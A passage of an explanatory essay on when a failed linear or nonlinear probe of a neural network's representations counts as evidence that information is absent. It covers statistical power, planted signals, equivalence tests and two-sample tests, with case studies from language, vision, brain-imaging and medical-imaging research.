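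Two findings are evidence that the researchers didn't just search for labels that gave a good score. First, they could accurately control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic along the directions they had found, so the model uses these directions. Second, the result doesn't depend on one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes models with one to eight layers, trained on more than 20 million simulated games. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes for the relative board worked about equally well at a given layer in shallow and deep models.

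Extracting black and white requires computing an XOR, so the projector has to be non-linear, and its input also has to show whose turn it is. The relabelled probe's success therefore doesn't prove that a linear projector could extract the colour.

Image categories can have the same problem. An encoder might represent which way an animal faces relative to the camera, while the labels indicate whether it faces left or right in the picture. A probe trained on those labels could then fail even though the encoder represents the animal's pose precisely.

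### Same object, different objects

Sometimes the category is a relation between vectors, so no relabelling of single vectors helps. In *Does object binding naturally emerge in large pretrained vision transformers?* (2025), for example, Li, Salehi, Ungar and Kording asked whether an encoder's patch vectors show that two patches belong to the same object.

A linear probe that receives both vectors, $x$ and $y$, computes $w_1 \cdot x + w_2 \cdot y + b$. Suppose an image has two objects, and one component of each patch vector is 1 on the first object and −1 on the second. Two patches belong to the same object if this component has the same sign in both. This is the XOR pattern again, so no linear probe can separate same-object pairs from different-object pairs.

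A quadratic probe can also multiply components of one vector by components of the other:

$$x^\top M y + b$$

In the example, $M$ only has to pick out the product of the two components. With more objects, $M$ can compare several components at once and give a high score when they match. Li, Salehi and colleagues used this kind of quadratic probe to recover the relation from frozen patch vectors.

A quadratic probe can memorise more because of its extra capacity, but there is good reason to use one here, since "same" is a comparison and no sum of separate scores for the two patches can express it. The language model layers after the projector also multiply vectors together when they compute attention weights, so a quadratic probe isn't obviously more powerful than those layers.

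Binding also includes matching properties to objects, such as colours to shapes. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this with foveated probes, which use attention to select the relevant patches before pooling them. With the encoder unchanged, these probes recovered which colour belonged to which shape, whereas probes on a global average performed poorly in cluttered scenes.

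A small example shows how averaging can destroy this information completely. Suppose each patch vector is the sum of a code for its colour and a code for its shape. One image contains a red square and a blue circle of the same size, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. Both images have the average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle})$$

and no probe can tell them apart from it, however powerful. An attention probe whose $q$ points in the direction of "square" gives most of the weight to the square's patches. Its weighted average then contains mostly "red" in the first image and mostly "blue" in the second.

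The averaged vector in this example has lost the category, so the probe's failure on it is accurate. That failure isn't evidence against the encoder, which output separate patches. If the failing model's projector also receives separate patches, the result for the average doesn't apply to it. If the projector averages the patches first, the model has a real fault in the averaging step.

### A probe that couldn't read the prompt

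*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model, Gemma-4-31B, holds information about an option it is about to reject. The prompt described a set of states linked by rules, with two opening moves, A and B, that led along separate paths to rewards. The model answered with one letter. A probe had to identify the second state on the path the model did *not* choose, out of six candidates, using the model's vector just before the answer.

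The worlds came in pairs that differed in the unchosen path, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion in advance and opened the test data once. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, while independent guesses would get 1 in 36, or 2.8%. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

The model itself could do the task. In a separate check, it had chosen correctly in 48 of 60 worlds with paths of the same length. Together with the preregistered criterion and the untouched test data, this would make the result look like solid evidence that the model doesn't represent the path it rejects.

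The probe scored each candidate state $c$ with the formula

$$s(c \mid z) = z^\top U V^\top e(c)$$

where $z$ is the model's vector, $U$ and $V$ are matrices that the probe learns, and $e(c)$ is a vector for the state's name. To keep information about the paths from leaking in through the names, Sion took $e(c)$ from the model's input layer, outside any prompt. But the names were arbitrary and new in every family of worlds. The probe had to learn a translation from the model's internal vector to names in general, using 226 families for training when Sion selected its design.

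A probe can fail because it hasn't learned to read a category, even when the category is present. One probe failed to name a state on the path the model rejected. Sion later gave probes of this design an easier task, naming a state that the prompt explicitly links to the chosen move, and they scored close to chance. Related probes for other states on the paths had shown the same weakness, with 80–93% accuracy on training families and 24–31% on new ones. The model's vectors were informative, since ordinary linear probes could read its choice from them with 97–100% accuracy. But this probe couldn't read names from them, so its failure on the rejected path doesn't tell us whether the model represented that path.

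Sion then represented each candidate by the model's own vector where its name appears in the prompt. The new probe identified the first state on the chosen path 96% of the time and got the original target right in both worlds for about 69% of pairs. Elimination could also explain this apparent reversal, because only two states in each world were two steps from the start, one on each path. A decoder that found the one on the chosen path and then picked the other got 81.8% of pairs right, more than the probe that looked for the target directly.

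The experiment therefore had to change. In the new version, the rejected path splits into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Two matched worlds differ in which branch leads to the reward. In the main condition, the choice and the vectors for the two candidate names are identical in both worlds, so a decoder that uses only those can't beat 50% accuracy.

The first probe in this version failed a check that Sion had set in advance. The check required it to identify the first state on the chosen path, out of 12 candidates, at least 80% of the time, and its accuracy was 39.9%. With a different layer and more training worlds, it reached 88.6%. It also identified the rewarded continuation 75.6% of the time for the chosen path and 52.1% of the time for the rejected path (p = 0.18).

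Sion explained why the first probe failed, but the result remained negative. The first probe couldn't have found the rejected path whether or not it was represented, and a much better probe didn't find it either. The later result is exploratory, and it varied with the order of the prompt. When the differing rules came before the names, so that the names' vectors could change too, the probe scored 70.3%. Sion decided against a final test of the main condition because 600 new families would have given only about a 35% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

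### Neurons that a brain scan averages away

In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared a fine measurement with a coarse one in regions of the macaque brain that respond to faces. They trained classifiers on recordings from individual neurons and on functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels.

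Both the neuron recordings and the scans revealed the angle from which a monkey saw a face. Neurons in the regions nearest the front of the brain also strongly encoded whose face it was, but the classifiers couldn't recover identity from the scans. The difference was largest in one region whose neurons encode both viewpoint and identity. A researcher with only the scanner would have found viewpoint there and might have concluded that identity was absent.

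Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to weak clustering. Neurons that prefer the same identity aren't close together, and a voxel covers many thousands of neurons. Suppose each neuron responds one unit more to face A than to face B, or one unit less, at random. The average difference over $n$ neurons is then typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ units. With 100,000 neurons, that is about 0.003 units, which can easily be lost in the scanner's noise. If neighbouring neurons had the same preference, whole voxels would respond more to one face, and the classifier could use the difference.

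A probe's success with one category shows only that it can detect categories stored in a similar way. The scanner detected viewpoint, but that didn't show it could have detected identity, because the two are laid out differently in the tissue. Similarly, BedBench's first probes estimated the total number of blocks quite well but did poorly on colours, using the same averaged vectors.

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit exactly. When their measurements are coarse, it is usually because they chose to save an average over patches or keep only the leading principal components. Those components can leave out a low-variance direction that determines the category, as the narrow projector did in the earlier three-coordinate example.

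### A rescue that changes the patient

If a probe fails but the network does well after being fine-tuned on the category, the signal may still have been absent from the frozen representation, because fine-tuning can change that representation.

In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 2,619 scans from 788 patients to describe kidney lesions. Their best encoder, SuPreM, had been pretrained to outline organs in abdominal scans. A linear probe on its frozen features reached an AUROC of 0.605, and fine-tuning reached 0.840. Liang and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the encoder's transferable signal is "unlocked only through task-specific fine-tuning".

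"Unlocked" suggests that the frozen features already held the signal. The two scores don't show this, because fine-tuning also updated the encoder and may have added the signal to its features. The encoder's learning rate was a tenth of the new layers' rate, which Liang and colleagues found necessary to preserve what the encoder had learned before. A low rate makes large changes less likely but doesn't rule them out over 30 passes through the data.

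The strongest reply is that pretraining clearly mattered, but it could have helped without the encoder's output containing information about lesions. In a separate comparison under identical fine-tuning, SuPreM reached an AUROC of 0.768 for detecting an abnormal kidney, while the same architecture reached only 0.541 from random weights. Suppose an early layer detects a texture typical of cysts and a later layer discards that information because outlining organs doesn't require it. No probe on the output could find it. Fine-tuning would only have to adjust the later layer to preserve the information, which is much easier than learning to detect the texture from scratch.

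Liang and colleagues could test whether the linear probe missed a signal by freezing SuPreM, as the BedBench researchers froze Qwen's encoder, and training their full detection head on SuPreM's separate spatial features, using the same scans. If the result came close to 0.840, the linear probe had missed the signal. If it stayed near 0.605, the frozen features might lack the signal, or the larger head might have missed it too.

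## When a failed probe is evidence of absence

A probe can score low even when the signal is present. How strongly a low score supports absence therefore depends on the probe's *power*, the probability that it detects a signal of a stated size. If the probe would detect a signal of that size 95 times in 100, its failure is strong evidence that no such signal exists. If it would detect the signal only one time in four, it would probably fail whether or not the signal was there.

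### From power to belief

With 100 independent test items and two equally common categories, a probe has to get 59 right to beat guessing at the 5% level. Suppose the vectors do contain a weak signal, and the trained probe's true accuracy is 55%. It gets at least 59 right with probability

$$\sum_{i=59}^{100}\binom{100}{i}(0.55)^{i}(0.45)^{100-i} \approx 0.24$$

so the test misses the signal about 76% of the time. A probe that is only guessing falls short of 59 about 95.6% of the time. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a researcher gave to the signal before the test, and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, here 4.4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failure is

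$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{power})}{\pi\,(1-\text{power}) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

If a researcher started at 50%, the probability that the category is present after the failed test is $0.76/(0.76+0.956)$, or 44%, only six points lower. With 95% power, it would have fallen to $0.05/(0.05+0.956)$, or about 5%.

Quadrupling the number of items to 400 lowers the threshold to 217 correct answers, or 54.25%. The table again uses an even prior.

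| Probe's true accuracy | Power, 100 items | Belief after a failure | Power, 400 items | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% | 44% | 64% | 28% |
| 60% | 62% | 28% | 99% | 1% |
| 65% | 91% | 8% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A researcher needs about 1,100 items for 95% power to detect a true accuracy of 55%. Cross-validated scores vary more than independent answers, so tests that use them usually have less power than this estimate suggests.

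The prior matters too. If the full model sometimes names the category correctly, a researcher might start with a 90% probability that the category is present in the representation. If a probe with 95% power then fails to find it, that probability is still 32%.

### Too little training

These calculations use the trained probe's accuracy, which can be far below the best accuracy possible from the vectors. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) points out that the power of such a test depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the size of the test set. With a fixed number of examples and a single split, a larger test set leaves fewer examples for training.

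Suppose the vectors of two categories form two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with their centres $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. A simple classifier uses only the difference between the two average vectors in its training set. With $n$ training examples, half from each category, its accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $4d/n$ comes from noise in the two averages. With $\Delta = 1$ and unlimited training data, the classifier would be right 69% of the time. With 1,024 components and realistic amounts of data, it does worse.

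| Training examples | True accuracy | Power with 100 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 95% |

A *learning curve* plots the held-out score against the number of training examples. If the curve stays at chance from 100 examples to 10,000, that is much better evidence of absence than any single score, because the signal in this example would have raised the score by 13 points. A short curve is weak evidence, because going from 100 examples to 200 would raise accuracy by only about one point, too little to detect with 100 test items. A curve can also stay low and then climb steeply, as it did for BedBench's attention probes between 200 and 800 objects.

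### Planting a signal

Real vectors are not round clouds, so a researcher can measure power more directly by adding a known signal to them. For each example with vector $h$ and category $y$, the researcher computes

$$h' = h + a\,v_y$$

where $v_y$ is a fixed vector for the category and $a$ is the dose. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including the folds and the choice of penalty. The share of repetitions that detect the planted signal is the power at that dose. Several doses show how weak a signal can get before the test misses it. A dose has no natural unit, so it helps to report the accuracy that each one produces.

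The direction of $v_y$ affects whether a probe detects the planted signal. In simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues, regularised tests did well when the categories differed along a high-variance direction. When they differed along a low-variance direction, regularisation hid the difference and unregularised tests did better. A penalty on large weights is a form of regularisation, so a penalised probe might find a signal planted along a high-variance direction but miss the network's own signal along a low-variance one. Planting signals along both kinds of direction would reveal this problem.

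A planted signal can also be non-linear. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the researcher can draw a random sign $s$ for each example, then add $s$ along one direction and $sy$ along another. This creates an XOR pattern, which logistic regression can't find however strong the signal is. The researcher can then test whether a larger probe finds the pattern with the available examples, though planted signals can only test for encodings that someone has thought of.

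### Known categories and larger probes

A planted signal is artificial, so testing the probe on a category the network is known to encode is also useful, as "Before the Choice" did with the first state on the chosen path. A probe that succeeds on such a category could still miss the target, because the network may store the target differently. The best comparison is a category with the same possible labels as the target, read from the same vectors.

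A series of probes from simple to complex can detect more kinds of encoding than a single probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) cites the objection that models are rarely trained to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect that it will be. It proposes judging probes by both accuracy and complexity, and keeping those that are simpler and more accurate than the others. A held-out score that stays at chance as the probes grow more complex supports a claim of absence. If training accuracy rises at the same time, the probes are using the extra capacity to memorise. But the same pattern appears when a non-linear signal exists and the larger probes have too few examples to learn it. Testing the probes on a planted non-linear signal can distinguish absence from a lack of examples.

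### How small is small enough?

A score that doesn't beat guessing may still be compatible with a useful signal. If a probe gets 52 of 100 items right, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its accuracy is about

$$0.52 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{100}} \approx 0.60$$

With 208 right out of 400, the bound is about 56%.

An *equivalence test* uses this bound to decide whether any signal is negligible. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses the smallest accuracy that would matter, and then calls any signal negligible only if the upper bound falls below that accuracy. With a limit of 55% and 400 items, the probe must get no more than 203 right. When there is no signal, this happens only 64% of the time, so the test would fail to confirm 36% of true absences. As with power, raising the 64% to 95% takes about 1,100 items.

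The accuracy that a failed probe must rule out should depend on the decision the test informs. If engineers would retrain a projector only for a category that a readout could get right 70% of the time, 100 items may be enough, since a score of 50% on them has an upper bound of about 58%. That bound applies only to this probe with this much training, and a different probe could still exceed it.

### Two targets at one position

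Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) combined most of these controls in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, which studied whether a probe can tell when a language model has settled on an answer during its written reasoning. Their puzzles had several named candidates, one of them correct. Just before the model writes a candidate's name, its internal vector must contain the information needed to write that name, so a probe might detect the upcoming word instead of a decision.

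They therefore took the vector just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, using cases where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe of the same small kind to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. With 353 such positions in Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

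The next mention is a good known category because it uses the same names and vectors as the final answer. At layer 16 the probe could decode neither target, so its low score for the final answer there is only weak evidence of absence. From layer 20 onward it decoded the next mention more than 90% of the time, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed near chance.

The final answer failed under a strict threshold. Han and colleagues required a score at least three standard errors above guessing, and the final answer's score was 1.7 above. It would have passed a conventional one-sided 5% test, which requires only 1.645. The strict threshold reduces false positives but makes a failure weaker evidence of absence. The final answer did pass on a broader set of 883 positions, scoring 23.2% against 18.7% for guessing, though some of those positions came after the model had named the answer. If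 the true excess was the same 4.5 points in the narrower set of 353 positions, the strict test had only about a 22% chance of detecting it. Han and colleagues say they can't tell whether the weak signal is absent from the narrower set or the sample is too small to detect it.

They also inserted the final answer by adding the correct candidate's vector at several strengths. The last row of the table is for a public set of logic puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

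| Setting | Guessing | Nothing planted | Full dose | One tenth | About one thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, own puzzles | 18.6% | 22.1% | 97.5% | 31.7% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own puzzles | 19.2% | 24.0% | 86.7% | 28.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public puzzles | 17.3% | 16.6% | 87.9% | 17.7% | – |

In the first row, any natural signal along the planted direction is probably weaker than one thirtieth of the full dose. In the second row, it could be between one thirtieth and one tenth. In the third, the probe did not detect the one-tenth dose, so its low score rules out only a fairly strong signal. The final answer's score was lowest on the public puzzles, where the test was also least sensitive.

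For the capacity series, Han and colleagues used vectors from before the model had begun to reason. They trained four probes, the largest with 6.3 million weights, and let them overfit. Training accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9%. Held-out accuracy stayed between 15.7% and 19.3% at every stage of training, where guessing would give 17.6%. There may have been little to find, since Llama did no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning. However, the planted signals were at other positions, so they don't show that the largest probe would have found a non-linear signal here. The vectors were also averages over the lines of the puzzle, which could have blurred such a signal.

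### Why "not detected"

Han and colleagues next looked for an early answer signal in MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. They first represented each option by the vector of its text. The options were too similar for the probe to recover a planted signal, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then gave each answer position its own fixed code. The probe recovered this planted code 100% of the time at full dose and 88.2% of the time at one tenth of that dose.

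They scored the unaltered vectors only after this. The probe was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for chance and 27.6% for always picking the most common position. They had called this outcome "No Early Belief" in their internal plan, but renamed it "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected" to avoid implying evidence of absence.

They had good reasons to change the name. The planted code shows that the probe can read that code, but the model might store its answer in another form. The test also covered only one layer and one position under one prompt. They had not set the smallest effect that mattered beforehand, so this was not an equivalence test. The reported figures imply roughly 1,160 questions and an upper bound on accuracy of about 28.7%. That would exclude a true accuracy of 30% but not 28%, and choosing between those limits after seeing the score would prove nothing.

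Another of their experiments shows how much the result can depend on the setup. In Qwen3-8B, an attention probe given the vectors from all the reasoning so far predicted the final answer on MMLU far better than the baseline. It led by 40 points even before the model had referred to any option by letter. The two results don't conflict, because the model, the positions and the probe all differed from the earlier test. But readers could easily have misread "absent" as a claim about the model in general.

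Han and colleagues' attention probe failed to learn the next mention on their own puzzles. In Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only two of 12 probes. In Qwen3-8B, one run at each layer ended with a higher training loss than it began with. They computed no accuracies for either model and wrote that a probe that fails to train is not evidence of absence. They were surely right, because their much smaller probe had correctly decoded the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B 96.6% of the time on the same kind of puzzle, although at different positions and with different settings. Checking that the training loss fell is the easiest way to test whether a failure means anything, and it should come before the other tests.

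### Codes that nobody tried

Yetman regards one probe's failure as poor evidence of absence, because another probe might still succeed, just as an adult might follow scavenger hunt clues that a child can't. But Yetman counts the failure of *all* attempted probes as "strong (though defeasible)" evidence that the information isn't there, and so recommends trying many different probes.

The obvious objection is that the attempted probes cover few of the codes that a network could use. Let $q$ be the probability that, if the category is present, at least one of the attempted probes could read it. Suppose also that these probes never miss a code they can read. Starting from an even prior, the probability that the category is present after they all fail is

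$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The remaining probability that the category is present is 9% when $q$ is 0.9 and 33% when $q$ is 0.5. More test items can't lower it. Ten logistic regressions with different penalties barely raise $q$, because they all miss the same encodings. If "present" includes any form at all, even the equivalent of encrypted text, $q$ may be close to zero, and the failures then leave the prior almost unchanged. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, for example, the text of each puzzle determines its answer, so vectors that preserve the text contain the answer in this sense before the model has worked anything out.

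A projector, like a probe, can't read every code, so the relevant $q$ for an engineer is the probability that the probe could read the category *if the projector could*. A probe made from a fresh copy of the projector and a linear readout can represent everything that the projector and such a readout could extract, so $q$ is close to 1 if the copy trains well. With 95% power, a failure can then lower the probability that the projector could read the category to about 5%. The engineer can conclude that retraining this projector is unlikely to help, though another network might still find the category.

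A probe that copies the projector may be at a disadvantage, because a projector often trains on far more images than a researcher can label. The language model after the projector can also extract information that a linear readout can't. In Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams, an arrow's direction became readable only inside the language model. If engineers are willing to retrain the language model too, the probe has to match the projector and language model together before its failure is strong evidence about the encoder.

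Low probe accuracy seems insufficient to show that a representation contains no information about a category in any form. It seems reasonable, though, to infer that the representation lacks a signal of a specified size that a specified family of readers could use, if tests have shown that the probe would usually detect such a signal.

### Testing for a difference without a classifier

Counting correct answers discards information, because an example just on the right side of the boundary counts as much as one far from it. A *two-sample test* compares the vectors of the two categories directly. The classic version, Hotelling's, measures the distance between the average vectors $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$, scaled by the estimated covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$:

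$$T = (\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1)$$

Testing whether the categories' means differ suits logistic regression well, because Belrose and colleagues proved that it has something to learn only when the true means differ. The test's original formula works poorly when the vectors have about as many components as there are examples, so researchers use regularised versions.

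Rosenblatt and colleagues compared a two-sample test with a test of a linear classifier's accuracy, using brain scans from about 200 people who had listened to human voices and other sounds. With the same control on false discoveries, the two-sample test found a difference in 1,232 small brain regions and the accuracy test found one in 441. Only 399 regions appeared in both lists, so a researcher who relied on accuracy would have reported a failed probe in more than 800 regions where the two-sample test found a difference.

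*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) compares the accuracy of a standard linear classifier with the corresponding two-sample test for detecting weak differences between Gaussian categories. When the categories are equally common, accuracy has a relative efficiency of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.564, so it needs about 1.8 times as many examples for the same power. The gap narrows when extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian.

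Rosenblatt and colleagues never found accuracy preferable for detecting a signal in high-dimensional data, but Kim and colleagues recommend a flexible classifier when data are abundant and structured and nobody can say in advance how the categories will differ, as with photographs of two beetle species. They recommend a tailored two-sample test when data are scarce and the likely difference is easy to specify.

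For a frozen encoder it makes sense to use both a probe and a two-sample test. If the two-sample test finds a difference that the probe missed, the researcher should not report that the vectors are the same in both categories. But with enough examples, the test can also detect a difference that supports only 50.5% accuracy, which is useless to a projector. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept accuracy as the measure when the question is whether a particular predictor can extract the information. To raise the power of an accuracy-based test, they suggest larger test sets, stronger regularisation than is best for prediction, and a bootstrap in place of ordinary folds. The bootstrap trains many classifiers on samples drawn with replacement and tests each example only on classifiers that didn't train on it.

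### Wording the verdict

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) interprets low accuracy from logistic regression as a sign that information is "either not captured or is not linearly accessible". This is better than "absent", but it omits the possibility that the probe trained badly or on too few examples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that leaves room for every explanation:

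$$\text{probe's loss} = H(Y) - I(R;Y) + \text{probe's error}$$

For a balanced yes-or-no category, a probe loss of 1 bit could mean that the representation holds no information about the category and the probe adds no error, or that the representation holds 1 bit of information and the probe adds 1 bit of error. A report that the category is absent should therefore include evidence that the probe's error was small. A positive result does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access.

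With invented numbers for two species of orchid, a positive result might read:

Logistic regression on the frozen vectors that enter the projector identified the species correctly in 81% of 1,200 test photographs, none of which showed a plant from the training set. The highest of 200 scores with shuffled labels was 54%. Some setting of the projector's weights would therefore let a linear readout of its output do as well on similar photographs. The test does not show that the model uses this information, or that the probe relies on the species rather than something correlated with it.

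A null result has to say what the test could have found:

Logistic regression did not detect the species. It classified 610 of 1,200 test photographs correctly (50.8%), with a 95% upper bound of 53.2%. The smallest accuracy that would matter had been set in advance at 55%. The same procedure detected a planted linear signal that allowed 55% accuracy in 193 of 200 runs. These results are strong evidence against a linear signal of that size in the form tested. A non-linear classifier, or a linear one trained on more examples, might still detect the species.

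If the controls fail, the report should make no claim about the category:

The probe got 51% of the photographs right, but it also missed a planted signal at the largest dose, so its score is not evidence for or against the presence of the species.
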